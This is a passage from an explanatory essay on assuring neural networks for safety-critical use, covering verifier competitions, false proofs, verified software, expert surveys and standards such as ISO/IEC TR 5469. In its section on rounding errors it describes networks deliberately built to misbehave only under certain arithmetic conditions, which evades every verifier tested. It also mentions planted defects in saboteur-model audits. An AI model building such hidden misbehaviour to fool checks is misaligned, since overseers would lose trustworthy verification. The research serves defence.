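Neither expression can be negative, so *y* never is. Branch-and-bound verifiers work this way. They compute bounds, split any case where the bounds are too loose, and repeat. The method is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. But each ReLU whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so fifty of them can produce about 10¹⁵. Good bounds make most splits unnecessary, but the worst case still grows exponentially.

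### What the best verifiers can settle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, together 94% of the queries. It left 208 unsettled and got one wrong.

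| Task | Weights in the network | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
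| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard a query about it is. Some queries about the largest network let only a single pixel vary, which makes them easier. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when tiny, because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

Whoever proposes a set of queries chooses their difficulty and time limit, so the 94% doesn't measure the share of all interesting questions that verifiers can answer. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out queries that a simple method can prove. The time limit is 20 seconds for each sentence query and 116 seconds for each aircraft query.

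The aircraft queries come closest to what a safety engineer would want to know. The networks output turning advice for pilots, and engineers have written ten properties for them. One is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The first verifiers took seconds to days on these queries and never finished some of them. α,β-CROWN now settles many in about two seconds.

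### Certified accuracy

Most of the image queries are about robustness. The analyst takes a photograph and asks whether changing any or all of its pixel values by up to a small amount can change the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no such change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make these proofs easier. The figures cover 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

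| Photographs | Largest change per pixel value | Correct on the original | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A wider version of the first network classified more of the original images correctly (85.4%) but was harder to verify. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images, and certified accuracy fell to 60.3%.

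A single proof in the first row can cover more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ pictures, far more than anyone could test, but to a person they all look like the same photograph. The proof doesn't cover new photographs, or the same scene in fog or from another angle. For new photographs, the 66% is a sampling estimate with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

Provability reduces accuracy, as adversarial training does. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the networks in the table make several times as many errors on unaltered images. These errors add to *n*, the new risk that a technique introduces, and could easily outweigh the benefit where tampering is rare.

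### How close verifiers have come to language models

The two sentence classifiers in the competition are meant for chatbots. One should recognize when a user asks whether the chatbot is a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Each has only about 4,000 weights, because a separate language model first turns the sentence into numbers, 30 of which reach the classifier. To build a query, researchers varied a sentence by adding typing errors, changing words and paraphrasing, then drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

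The best tools settled all 1,080 of these queries, finding counterexamples to 61% of them and proving the rest. It is hard to say what either result means for users. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that the researchers didn't think of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs also don't cover the much larger model that produces the numbers.

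The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, who develop one of the competing tools, are working toward a method for large GPT models. Murray notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) that researchers have applied another approach, Lipschitz certification, to models with billions of weights. It puts a limit on how fast a network's output can change and checks whether the leading answer is far enough ahead. This takes only milliseconds per input, so a developer could run it on every input in service. But it shows only that similar inputs get the same answer, which may be wrong.

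### False proofs

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so they can produce false proofs. A false proof gives people a reason to stop looking for failures, whereas testers who find none still know that their search was incomplete.

Researchers have tested verifiers for such bugs by planting defects in networks and checking whether the verifiers miss them. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying nearly everything around them correctly. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong search methods failed to find. α,β-CROWN, in one of its modes, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, each gave false proofs that 10 of the 206 did not exist. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, and PyRAT gave none.

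α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made errors only on networks with a certain kind of averaging layer, and on one of those networks they got all nine queries wrong. Both relied on the same software library, which treated two settings of this layer as always equal. A regulator who checked one tool's proof with the other would have received the same false proof. The developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

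The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou appeared to prove every query about the small transformers, but people later discovered that the proofs were wrong. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proving all 200 of those queries, whereas the overall winner proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The researchers who chose the queries had removed those with easily found counterexamples, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence that ACT's proofs are correct.

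Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026, counting false proofs and faulty or missing counterexamples. One tool gave 955 wrong answers because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Another, SobolBox, received credit for 204 proofs, although it only searches for violations and reports success when the search suggests there are none. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

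A better safeguard is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The competition's organizers don't yet require such proofs, but want to eventually.

### Real numbers and real computers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in use, because most verifiers model a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while computers round after every step. For example, in the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

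In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof of robustness. They adjusted the brightness of 64 test images until the network was only just provably robust on each, then searched for nearby images that the network misclassified. They repeated the search with five ways of running the network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out. On CIFAR-10, they found one for 25 of the 32 images with one way of running the network and for only 6 with another, although the network and the verifier were the same. Because they chose borderline images, the failure rate for ordinary images should be much lower.

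An attacker can widen the gap between the network a verifier checks and the one that runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's additions and misbehave only under certain conditions. Every verifier they tested missed the misbehaviour. Calculating more precisely during verification doesn't help, because the proof still covers the network as computed with exact arithmetic, not as it runs.

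Murray's results show that the risk from rounding errors depends heavily on who built the network. He studied a certifier that he and two colleagues had formally verified. On three ordinary networks, he found false certificates only for input changes of around a millionth or less, and none at the sizes people normally care about. He then added a million to certain values inside a network that reads handwritten digits and subtracted the effect at the next step. The two changes almost cancel out in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves large errors. The altered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false. A regulator could therefore reasonably ignore rounding for a model its developer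 built honestly, but not for a model of unknown origin.

Murray's remedy is to calculate separately how far rounding can move the outputs and to require a correspondingly larger lead for the winning answer. The new certifier rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted and takes milliseconds per image, but it covers only fairly simple networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further and tries to verify the code that runs the network, including all its rounding. Its largest networks have 170,000 weights, while the largest in the competition has about 800 times as many.

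### What happened to verified software

Conventional software offers better evidence of what a proof is worth, because people have tested verified programs as hard as unverified ones.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, translated them with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers over three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers found a few bugs in CompCert's unverified parts but none in its verified stages after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding stages.

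This is close to the controlled comparison that service records lack, since all the compilers underwent the same kind of test. CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than the other compilers, and its developers were unusually skilled, so the proof may not be the only reason for the result. But a complete absence of bugs is hard to explain without the proof.

One of CompCert's errors came from its description of a processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a certain number in an instruction. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but it did not hold for the real one.

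Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found many more problems of this sort in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that keep shared data consistent across several computers, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs violated assumptions behind the proofs, and none was in the verified protocols. Most occurred where verified code met unverified code, such as the operating system. The researchers then wrote tests for these places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

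Proof and testing therefore complement each other well if the testers know what the proof does not cover. Repeating tests of the verified protocols would probably have found nothing.

### All of one class and none of the rest

These results suggest a simple formula for what a proof is worth. Let *v* be the share of a system's risk that comes from failures the property rules out. Let *f* be the fraction of that risk that survives because the proof is false or one of its assumptions fails. Then

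remaining risk fraction = (1 − *v*) + *vf* + *n*.

| Share of the risk that the property covers | Part of it that survives | Remaining risk fraction, if *n* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.145 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.01 |

Even a perfect proof must cover 90% of the risk to justify a whole integrity level by itself. A test that misses 40% of defects of every kind leaves 40% of the risk, assuming perfect repairs. A perfect proof leaves less than that only if *v*, the share of the risk it covers, is above 60%. Which technique is better therefore depends on the mix of defects, so the partial order described earlier does not rank them.

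The same kind of proof can therefore deserve very different grades. For a camera that inspects parts in a closed factory, tiny malicious changes to pixels cause practically no failures, so a proof of robustness to them removes almost no risk. For a malware filter, attackers may cause most of the failures, but they aren't limited to the small changes that the proof covers.

The share is probably largest for small controllers whose surroundings obey known physics. One set of queries in the competition concerns networks meant to show that a controlled system will stay within safe limits. The property has to hold for every state the system can be in, not just near some test inputs. The best tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six, for systems whose state is described by two to six numbers. Such a proof could cover nearly all the risk from the controller itself, as long as the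 equations describe the real machine well enough. However, nobody appears to have measured *v* for any of these tasks, and a committee would need at least a rough figure to grade the proof.

### The case for understanding the design

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that developers of a critical component should not rely on tests alone and need a nearly complete understanding of how it behaves. On this view, a developer who spent the money on more tests because proofs cover so little would still need that understanding.

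If a component passes 3,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But if its failure rate were just under that limit, it would almost certainly fail within the next 10,000 uses. The tests therefore provide reassurance for only about as many uses as there were tests.

Now suppose that people who understand the design are 99% sure that it has no dangerous fault at all. Write *g* for this probability and *p* for the failure rate if there is a fault. The chance that the component gets through *N* uses without failing is

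*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

However large *N* becomes, this never falls below 99%. The bounds from the two kinds of evidence can also be multiplied. If tests have shown that *p* is at most 0.001, the average failure rate is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is a hundred times lower than the bound from the tests alone. Establishing it by sampling would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

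The weak point is *g*, the probability that the assumptions hold, because a proof doesn't provide it and someone has to estimate it. The developers of the three verified systems might well have wrongly put it above 99% before Fonseca and colleagues examined those systems.

The argument is harder to apply to a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer to rely on simpler components that guard the model. A verifier can still supply a high *g* for one class of failure even if nobody understands the network, because branch-and-bound works through the cases without explaining the network's behavior. For other classes of failure, developers still have to rely on sampling.

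### Cheaper proofs and missing specifications

Proofs take a lot of work, which is one reason standards committees have reserved them for the highest levels. In 2026 AI made large machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. Murray, for example, worked with AI systems to develop a theory of rounding errors in neural networks and write it in the language of Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Verifiers have also become easier to build. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build Vibecheck in two months. It was the runner-up in the 2026 competition, solving 92% of the queries with no wrong answers.

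By 2025, AI could write many small programs together with proofs that they were correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. The models succeeded on 82% of those in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. But the models didn't have to write the specifications themselves, and proving that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right.

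*New open tool*, an announcement of a program called claimcheck, calls the difference between what someone has proved and what they meant to prove the "intent gap". Claimcheck has a language model translate the proved statements back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with the requirement. In Murray's work, the human effort went into checking that the definitions, axioms and main theorems matched what he meant, while Rocq checked the proof steps. The certifier he ran is a separate, unverified Python program. In August 2026, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) still listed "high modeling cost" as the weakness of formal verification.

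For ordinary code, then, writing the right specification is probably the tighter limit now. For neural networks, the limit depends on the network and the property being checked. Where engineers can specify exactly what they want, as with the aircraft networks, the best verifiers already settle every query. For larger networks with simple properties, computing time is still the obstacle, and AI that writes proofs may not help much. Daggitt (2026) notes that even small networks have tens of millions of weights, and that writing one down can crash a general-purpose proof assistant.

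More computing power wouldn't help with the failures that matter most in a language model or a car's camera, because nobody can fully specify what the model should do. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately call what verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications".

One way around this is to let a second network define the property. The competition includes networks that draw a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network's estimates are wrong, the proof can hold even when the picture shows the car at the wrong distance. A developer could likewise try to prove that a chatbot never produces text that a particular classifier would label harmful,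 but the proof would not rule out the kinds of harm that the classifier misses. The developer would have to estimate how much it misses by sampling its errors, and the proof could be no more reliable than that sample.

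## How experts and standards committees rank the techniques

A committee that has to write rules now can't wait for research to measure how much of a system's risk a proof covers, or to establish whether planted defects resemble natural ones, but it can ask experts. Their opinions are evidence because they have seen systems fail and read the research. The strength of that evidence depends on what they were asked and how accurate their answers to similar questions have proved.

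### Agreement that a measure works

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts to judge 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take, and 76 completed the survey. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical services and harm from biological weapons.

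| Measure | Share who agreed, lowest to highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% to 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% to 86% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62% to 87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63% to 83% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

The survey had no separate entries for formal verification or interpretability, so it can't be used to rank them. It had an entry for data curation, but that is not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities.

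The survey did not ask how much a measure would reduce the risk, so ranking measures by agreement can put them in the wrong order. Suppose every expert thinks measure P cuts a risk by 10%, while half think measure Q cuts it by 90% and the rest think Q does nothing. P ranks first, with 100% agreement to Q's 50%, although the experts' estimates average a 45% reduction for Q and only 10% for P.

Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, that developers would carry it out properly and that a capable regulator would supervise them. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it leaves out one of the main reasons techniques fail. In the audit of saboteur models, for instance, success depended on who read the results.

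Small differences in the table mean little. With 76 respondents, a figure of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even in a random sample of experts. This sample was not random, because Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite. People from industry were also less likely to respond, making up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) covered more of the techniques in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Respondents rated each area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. They rated its tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

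| Research area | Importance, 1 to 5 (number of raters) | Tractability, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 |
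| Feature and circuit analysis (a branch of interpretability) | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 |

These scores put evaluations at the top and proofs near the bottom, but they are weak evidence for that order. The highest score comes from only three people, and interpretability appears both near the top and at the bottom. The raters also disagreed sharply about some areas. The seven ratings for feature and circuit analysis have a variance of 2.95. Given their average, that is possible only if at least one person strongly agreed that the area was important and at least one strongly disagreed.

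The question was also about what an area could achieve once researchers had solved its main problems, so interpretability could score highly even if today's interpretability tools were nearly useless. The raters may also have favored their own work, because O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written key papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. That is a sensible way to find people who understand formal verification, but their ratings are poor evidence of whether it deserves a higher grade than stress testing.

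### Judgments with a size attached

Some surveys do ask for probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".

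For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and still above 10% with mitigations. The panel therefore expected the whole package to cut this risk by a factor of less than 2.2. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about techniques one by one, so the answers don't indicate which part of the package the experts expected to reduce the risk. The researchers also caution that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

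The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to what a committee needs. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records, to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in various scenarios.

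| Scenario | Annual risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The other, which isn't a technique for assuring AI, was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together they cut the total risk by a factor of about three. They cut the risk added by AI from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, which is nearly tenfold and almost enough for an integrity level, though subtracting medians gives only a rough figure. The same answers therefore support two very different grades, depending on which risk the committee wants to reduce.

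Most of these experts predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. They may be better at judging safeguards than the pace of AI, but there is almost no opportunity to check, because an epidemic with a probability of 0.3% a year is so rare.

Forecasts of experiments are easier to check. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts with the outcome of Active Site's randomized trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. After the forecasters had learned the results and seen one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed noticeably. The narrower range is reassuring only if the trial's results bear on the risk of an epidemic, because people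 who share a mistaken assumption about that link will also converge.

The same design would suit assurance techniques. Before an experiment with planted defects, researchers could ask experts how often each tool will find them, and later give more weight to the experts whose estimates were closest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a suitable method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert gives a best guess and an interval around it, and the procedure is designed to reduce overconfidence. The paper uses it to estimate how much AI helps attackers, but experts could also use it to estimate the probability that a tool misses a defect.

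Finding the experts may be harder. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people know both a risk domain and AI development well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some wanted to know whether language models could stand in for experts, while others worried that nobody had validated the idea.

Asking more people also helps less than one might expect if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *ρ*. The average of *m* estimates then has an error variance of

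*σ*² [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*].

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, an invented figure, 76 experts provide only about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and 272 provide about as much as 3.3. Experts who attend the same conferences and read the same papers could easily have errors this correlated. The same problem arises when an audit is repeated with a tool that always misses the same defect.

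### How TR 5469 sorts uses and technologies

Standards committees also rely on judgment, but they have to turn it into instructions. Their main document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. As a technical report, it informs developers but does not bind them. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The ISO/IEC committee sorts AI in two ways, first by its role.

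| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't decide automatically, for example a diagnostic aid |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can't decide automatically |
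| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

A usage level, unlike an integrity level, doesn't depend on how much harm a failure could cause. An AI system that triggers an emergency stop belongs in A1 whether a failure would bruise someone's hand or kill a hundred people.

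The committee then sorts the technology by how well existing safety standards fit it:

- **Class I**: developers can build and review it with existing standards.
- **Class II**: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III**: nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

Parts of the same product can be in different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

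The committee's table gives only three kinds of advice for the 18 combinations of six usage levels and three classes. In eight cases, developers should apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards, and in five, no adequate methods are known. In the other five, which cover Class II at every level from A1 to C, developers need an "appropriate set of requirements". That wording is the same for a network that decides when to brake and one with only an indirect effect on safety, so developers have to work out how the requirements should differ from existing standards and the committee's literature review.

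The definition of Class II also assumes what a ranking should establish, because anyone who puts a network there must already believe that the available methods reduce its risk enough. In one of the committee's examples, a car uses a neural network to interpret camera images. The committee assigns it to A1 and Class II because developers can find methods for each property they want. For the training data, they might specify the weather and the types of road, have two people label every image, and have a third person label a random tenth of them. These are sensible precautions, but the example gives no estimate of how many dangerous errors they would prevent.

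Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, and explains how each technique applies to AI.

| Technique | Committee's interpretation for AI |
|---|---|
| Functional and black-box testing | Applicable |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a defined target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Static analysis | Applicable to general-purpose libraries, but can be more difficult for models |
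| Formal proof | Possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole application |
| Limit on module size | Applicable if developers count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |

The annex leaves out the columns that grade each technique by SIL. It is also meant for Class I, which mainly covers the software around a model. A developer can learn from the annex that probabilistic testing makes sense for AI, but not whether to rank it above a proof at SIL 3.

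One line of IEC's tables recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above, though according to TR 5469 the line is under review. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) misreads it as applying to AI in general. The paper explains the advice by saying that AI may make a design harder to understand, predict and test. These are plausible reasons for caution, but they don't measure how often such systems fail. The paper adds that ISO 26262, the car makers' standard, is the only one its authors know of that allows AI, and that it allows AI only in the sense that it doesn't mention it.

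ISO/IEC is preparing a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, closed on April 11, 2026. Committees can still change a document at that stage, so any grading of techniques by SIL in the drafts would not yet be final.

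### An annex with three grades

Annex C of TR 5469 contains one graded list for machine learning. It sets out measures for low, middle and high requirements, and each grade includes all the measures in the grades below it.

| Requirements | Robustness of the model | Coverage of risky conditions in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Standard precautions in training, such as cross-validation | Some examples of each major risk factor |
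| Middle | Adversarial training, and tests with adversarial examples | Every pair of relevant conditions |
| High | Calculation of how far an input can change safely, and formally checked training | A standard chosen for each risk, which may require every combination of three conditions |

The list ranks formal methods highest, as IEC does for conventional software. The committee took most of the annex from a single outside reference and did not assign failure rates to the grades.

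Although the grades are cumulative, a higher grade can be worse than a lower one, because some measures change the model. Adversarial training, which is added at the middle grade, can cause more errors on ordinary photographs. For a camera that nobody tries to fool, moving from the low grade to the middle one could therefore make the system more dangerous. Extra tests don't carry this risk, provided that developers repair what they find without adding new defects.

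The data column has a clearer logic. Suppose ten conditions affect a camera's images, such as the weather and the time of day, and each can take three values. They form 59,049 possible combinations, too many to collect, but only 405 pairs of values and 3,240 triples. A data set can contain every pair and still have no picture of a wheelchair user in snow at dusk. Requiring every triple would close that gap. Whether this requirement deserves a higher grade depends on how many failures need three conditions at once, and a committee could find out by counting the conditions that caused each recorded failure.

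### Proposals for AI integrity levels

Engineers who want to carry integrity levels over to machine learning disagree about whether using AI should change a system's level. Braband and Schäbe hold that it shouldn't, because in a hazard analysis engineers treat the control system as a black box and consider what happens if it behaves incorrectly. An AI system therefore gets the same safety integrity level (SIL) as any other system in its place.

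In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Diemert and colleagues add a second factor, the complexity of the task, which they assess by how varied the inputs are and how loosely the correct output is specified. They combine this complexity with the ordinary SIL to get an "AI-SIL", which guides the choice of development and verification techniques. Recognizing any pedestrian on any street would therefore call for more rigor than reading a fixed set of signs, even if a mistake were equally harmful.

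The two positions are compatible if a SIL is a target and an AI-SIL is a measure of the effort needed to reach it. Bishop's argument that the same techniques leave more faults in a larger program supports adjusting the effort, but the size of the adjustment has to be determined from evidence. Diemert and colleagues' examples from cars, aircraft and medicine show how to apply their scheme, but not whether systems with a higher AI-SIL need the additional techniques in order to fail as rarely as systems with a lower one.

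For *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) built a neural network that assesses an AI-based system against a set of requirements and outputs the SIL it can achieve, with an explanation. Such a tool can make assessors more consistent, but showing that systems rated SIL 2 fail less often than those rated SIL 1 would require comparing the ratings with failure rates.

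In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software requirements of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and judged which apply to supervised learning (training on labeled examples). They proposed new requirements where they saw gaps. The safety level is still the ASIL (Automotive Safety Integrity Level) set by the ordinary hazard analysis. Their reasoning is a good guide to whether a method makes sense for a neural network, which a committee needs to know first, but a method that applies can still find few faults.

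The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and leaves much of the choice of measures to developers, who have to justify their choices in an assurance argument. This moves the judgment from the committee to developers and assessors, who know the particular system better but still need to know how much each measure achieves.

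The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses two scales to set requirements for developers. The first is based on the role of the human. At Level 1 the AI assists people, at Level 2 it works with them as part of a team, and at Level 3 it acts with much more independence. The second is aviation's usual scale of how serious a failure would be. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. Level 2 adds objectives for cooperation between people and AI, and developers of more critical functions must meet more objectives or have someone independent check them. In the first edition of the guidance, EASA also expected to restrict machine learning in the most critical functions until the industry had more experience. These rules are based on regulators' judgment about what could go wrong, and EASA gives no measurement of how much any of them reduces failures.

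Grades from aviation would not transfer directly to other industries. In Lohn's comparison, aviation levels A to D correspond roughly to 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ failures per hour, so the failure rate changes by a factor of 100 with each level. Under IEC 61508 it changes by a factor of 10, so a technique that cut failures tenfold would be worth one level there but only half a level in aviation.

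Developers of general-purpose models have their own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which call for stronger safeguards as a model's capabilities grow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes these levels as a possible counterpart to SILs, while acknowledging long-standing reservations about SILs, and suggests that the industry develop common standards for the individual hazards the levels cover. A common standard would let outsiders compare companies' safeguards, but someone would still have to establish which safeguards are enough for each level.

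### Practice that worked

The committees' tables are defensible because they describe what experienced engineers already do, and some of those engineers have excellent records. Short made this point about railway signalling. Even if nobody can tell how much each technique contributes, a developer who adopts all of them has some reason to expect a similar result.

Decisions also can't wait for perfect data, and refusing to rank techniques has consequences. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for critical tasks that need a high SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track. The railways have made this choice without knowing how often the AI would fail. If a camera with a neural network would spot obstacles that drivers miss, people may be dying because no committee has said what would make it acceptable, but if the network would often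 fail, the caution is saving lives.

The defense is much stronger for signalling than for machine learning. A committee can codify successful practice only once such practice exists, and TR 5469 states that mature safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some forbid it. The report therefore had to draw on the research literature and on analogies with conventional software. An analogy can justify trying a technique, but a long record with other systems can't show how well the technique works on a trained model.

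Even in a mature field, experts can also agree on a figure that is wrong for a particular project. In the project that Bloomfield and Guerra studied, code and design reviews left more than two-thirds of the faults. A panel of experts who knew the published figures for such reviews might well have agreed on about a fifth.

Expert judgment is most useful when experts can see why a technique would or wouldn't reduce a risk. They can work out without measurements that a robustness proof does little for a camera in a closed factory, or that an A/B test will miss flattery that users enjoy. They are much less likely to know whether scaffolded prompts or activation oracles will find more hidden defects. In AuditBench, the answer depended on how researchers had planted the defects.

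A committee that has to decide anyway could record its guess as a number, such as "we expect this to cut failures by a factor of two to five". A later experiment could contradict that estimate, but not a rating of "highly recommended".

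## What the evidence implies for tiered regulation

A regulator writing a tiered rule must decide how much is at stake in each use of AI and, separately, what developers must do at each tier. The regulator can make the first decision, such as judging that missing a heart attack is worse than misfiling an invoice, without knowing whether a red team finds more defects than a sparse autoencoder. The weak evidence on ranking techniques affects only the second decision, and only if the regulator plans to reserve the strongest techniques for the highest tier.

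### Grading what is at stake

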